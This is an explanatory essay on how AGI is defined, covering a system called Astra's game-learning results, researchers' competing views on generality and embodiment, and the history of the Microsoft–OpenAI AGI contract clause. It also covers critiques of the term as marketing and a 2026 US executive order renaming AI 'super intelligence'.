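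ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has matched people on one kind of efficiency, the number of moves needed to master a new game. Joscha Bach, an AI researcher who helped establish the AGI field, described another kind to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. He said a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have learned from far less text, yet would still learn and reason better. Language models are trained on far more text than any person reads, so they are far from meeting this standard, which no human meets either.

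Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI arrived years ago. In a 2023 essay, he and the computer scientist Peter Norvig pointed out that language models could do many things nobody had directly trained them to do. He treats generality and performance as separate, as Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* does, and considers the first large language models general but not very good. On this view, Astra is a better AGI than those early models.

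In people, language is a distinct ability, and some patients who lose it after brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess. Agüera y Arcas says that language models have no such clean separation between language and reasoning, and that mastering language gave them access to a much wider range of tasks. If he is right, one couldn't have predicted from the brain's organization how these models would acquire their abilities.

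Goertzel calls the human level "an arbitrary point". He has been using Astra and says it does only what he could do himself, but faster. A human-level system doesn't have to outdo an expert, so this is no objection to calling it human-level. He also says Astra lacks a creative spark, a claim that is harder to test.

### A living body

Astra runs in data centres, where people and other machines supply its power and cooling, and nobody built it to regulate a body. It therefore has none of the vulnerability that Man and Damasio want to give machines. It also doesn't rebuild itself as a cell does.

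Its success counts against one version of the bodily view, the claim that abstract reasoning requires a body to regulate. The University of Western Australia's *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* makes the related claim that early experiences such as touch, movement and imitation ground people's abstract reasoning later in life, and that AI lacks this grounding. This may well be true of how children learn, but it is false that any system that reasons must have such grounding.

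In September 2026, OpenAI announced that AI had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. An internal model stronger than Astra produced the proof, and Astra then formalised and verified it. The AGI Society points out that the proof is weaker evidence about Astra because a different system found it. This difference doesn't affect the claim about bodies, since neither system has a body.

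The model did learn its mathematics from people who had bodies, but none of those people had written this proof.

Roli and colleagues argue more narrowly that a program cannot discover new uses for things because nothing matters to it. ARC-AGI-3 partly tests this. Astra found the goals without being told them, and it invented a compact notation to keep track of objects, rules and plans. But the games allow only a fixed set of actions, and their designers chose the goals. Roli and colleagues can fairly answer that cracking a coconut with an engine block is different, because nobody has listed the possible actions in advance.

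None of this shows whether machines feel anything. Seth's argument is about consciousness, and he never predicted that a system without a living body would fail at mathematics. These results also don't refute Barrett's claim about thinking "like us". In the study of news sources, models often reached the same conclusions as people but used different criteria. Barrett would expect this if human-level performance can come without human-like thought, but the study doesn't show that the missing ingredient is a body.

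### What depends on the definition

The large AI companies define AGI differently. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's definition of AGI as AI at least as capable as humans at "most cognitive tasks", which leaves out physical work. Microsoft's head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has written that people often see AGI as matching human performance at all tasks, which includes physical work. OpenAI's charter requires AI to outperform people at "most economically valuable work", with no exception for manual labour. The results on freelance projects suggest that AI falls well short of that standard even for work done on a computer, so Brockman's personal view that AGI is here is hard to reconcile with his company's charter.

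Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, prefers the term "transformative AI" and proposes an economic test for it. An AI agent passes the test for a job if an employer chooses to hire it without knowing it is an AI. Transformative AI arrives when agents can pass for half of all jobs, weighted by the money each involves. The weighting makes highly paid office work count for more than its share of workers.

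For several years, a great deal of money depended on what counted as AGI. Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, and their agreement came to include a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces how the two companies tried to make the clause workable.

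The charter's definition was too loose for a contract. The news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement instead counted OpenAI as having achieved AGI only when its systems could earn its early investors the maximum return they were due, about $100 billion in total. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it is not a measure of intelligence. A narrow product could earn that much if enough people bought it, and a system as able as any person might not if competitors offered the same thing cheaply.

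In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed the procedure again, so that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They removed the AGI terms on 27 April 2026. The Decoder reports that Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, however far the technology advances. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue until 2030, up to a limit, and also no longer depend on technical progress.

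Brockman's remarks in September therefore had no effect on the contract. A formal declaration of AGI a year earlier could have cost Microsoft valuable rights, and Fletcher and Khan argue that such a threshold may reward delay and ambiguity. Elon Musk, by contrast, stood to gain if AGI had already been reached, and his lawsuit against OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 and two related models were already a form of it.

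The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender think the ambiguity is useful to AI companies. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), they argue that a vague promise of something immensely powerful attracts private and public money and helps executives avoid accountability. They add that politicians use the same promise as a reason not to regulate AI, citing a ten-year ban on state AI laws that the US House of Representatives had passed.

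The history of the Microsoft contract partly supports Hanna and Bender. Microsoft and OpenAI wrote a precise definition of AGI for their own purposes, while for years the public had only the one in OpenAI's charter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has also called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age. But a term can be useful to its promoters and still describe something real, and Hanna and Bender describe chatbots as proficient only at predicting words, which fits the systems of 2026 badly.

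A US executive order of 29 September 2026 added to the confusion by telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" when they mean AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, so the new name covers spam filters as well as Astra. Researchers have used "superintelligence" since the 1990s for systems far beyond the best human minds, but an American official who says that super intelligence has arrived may now be referring to ordinary AI software.
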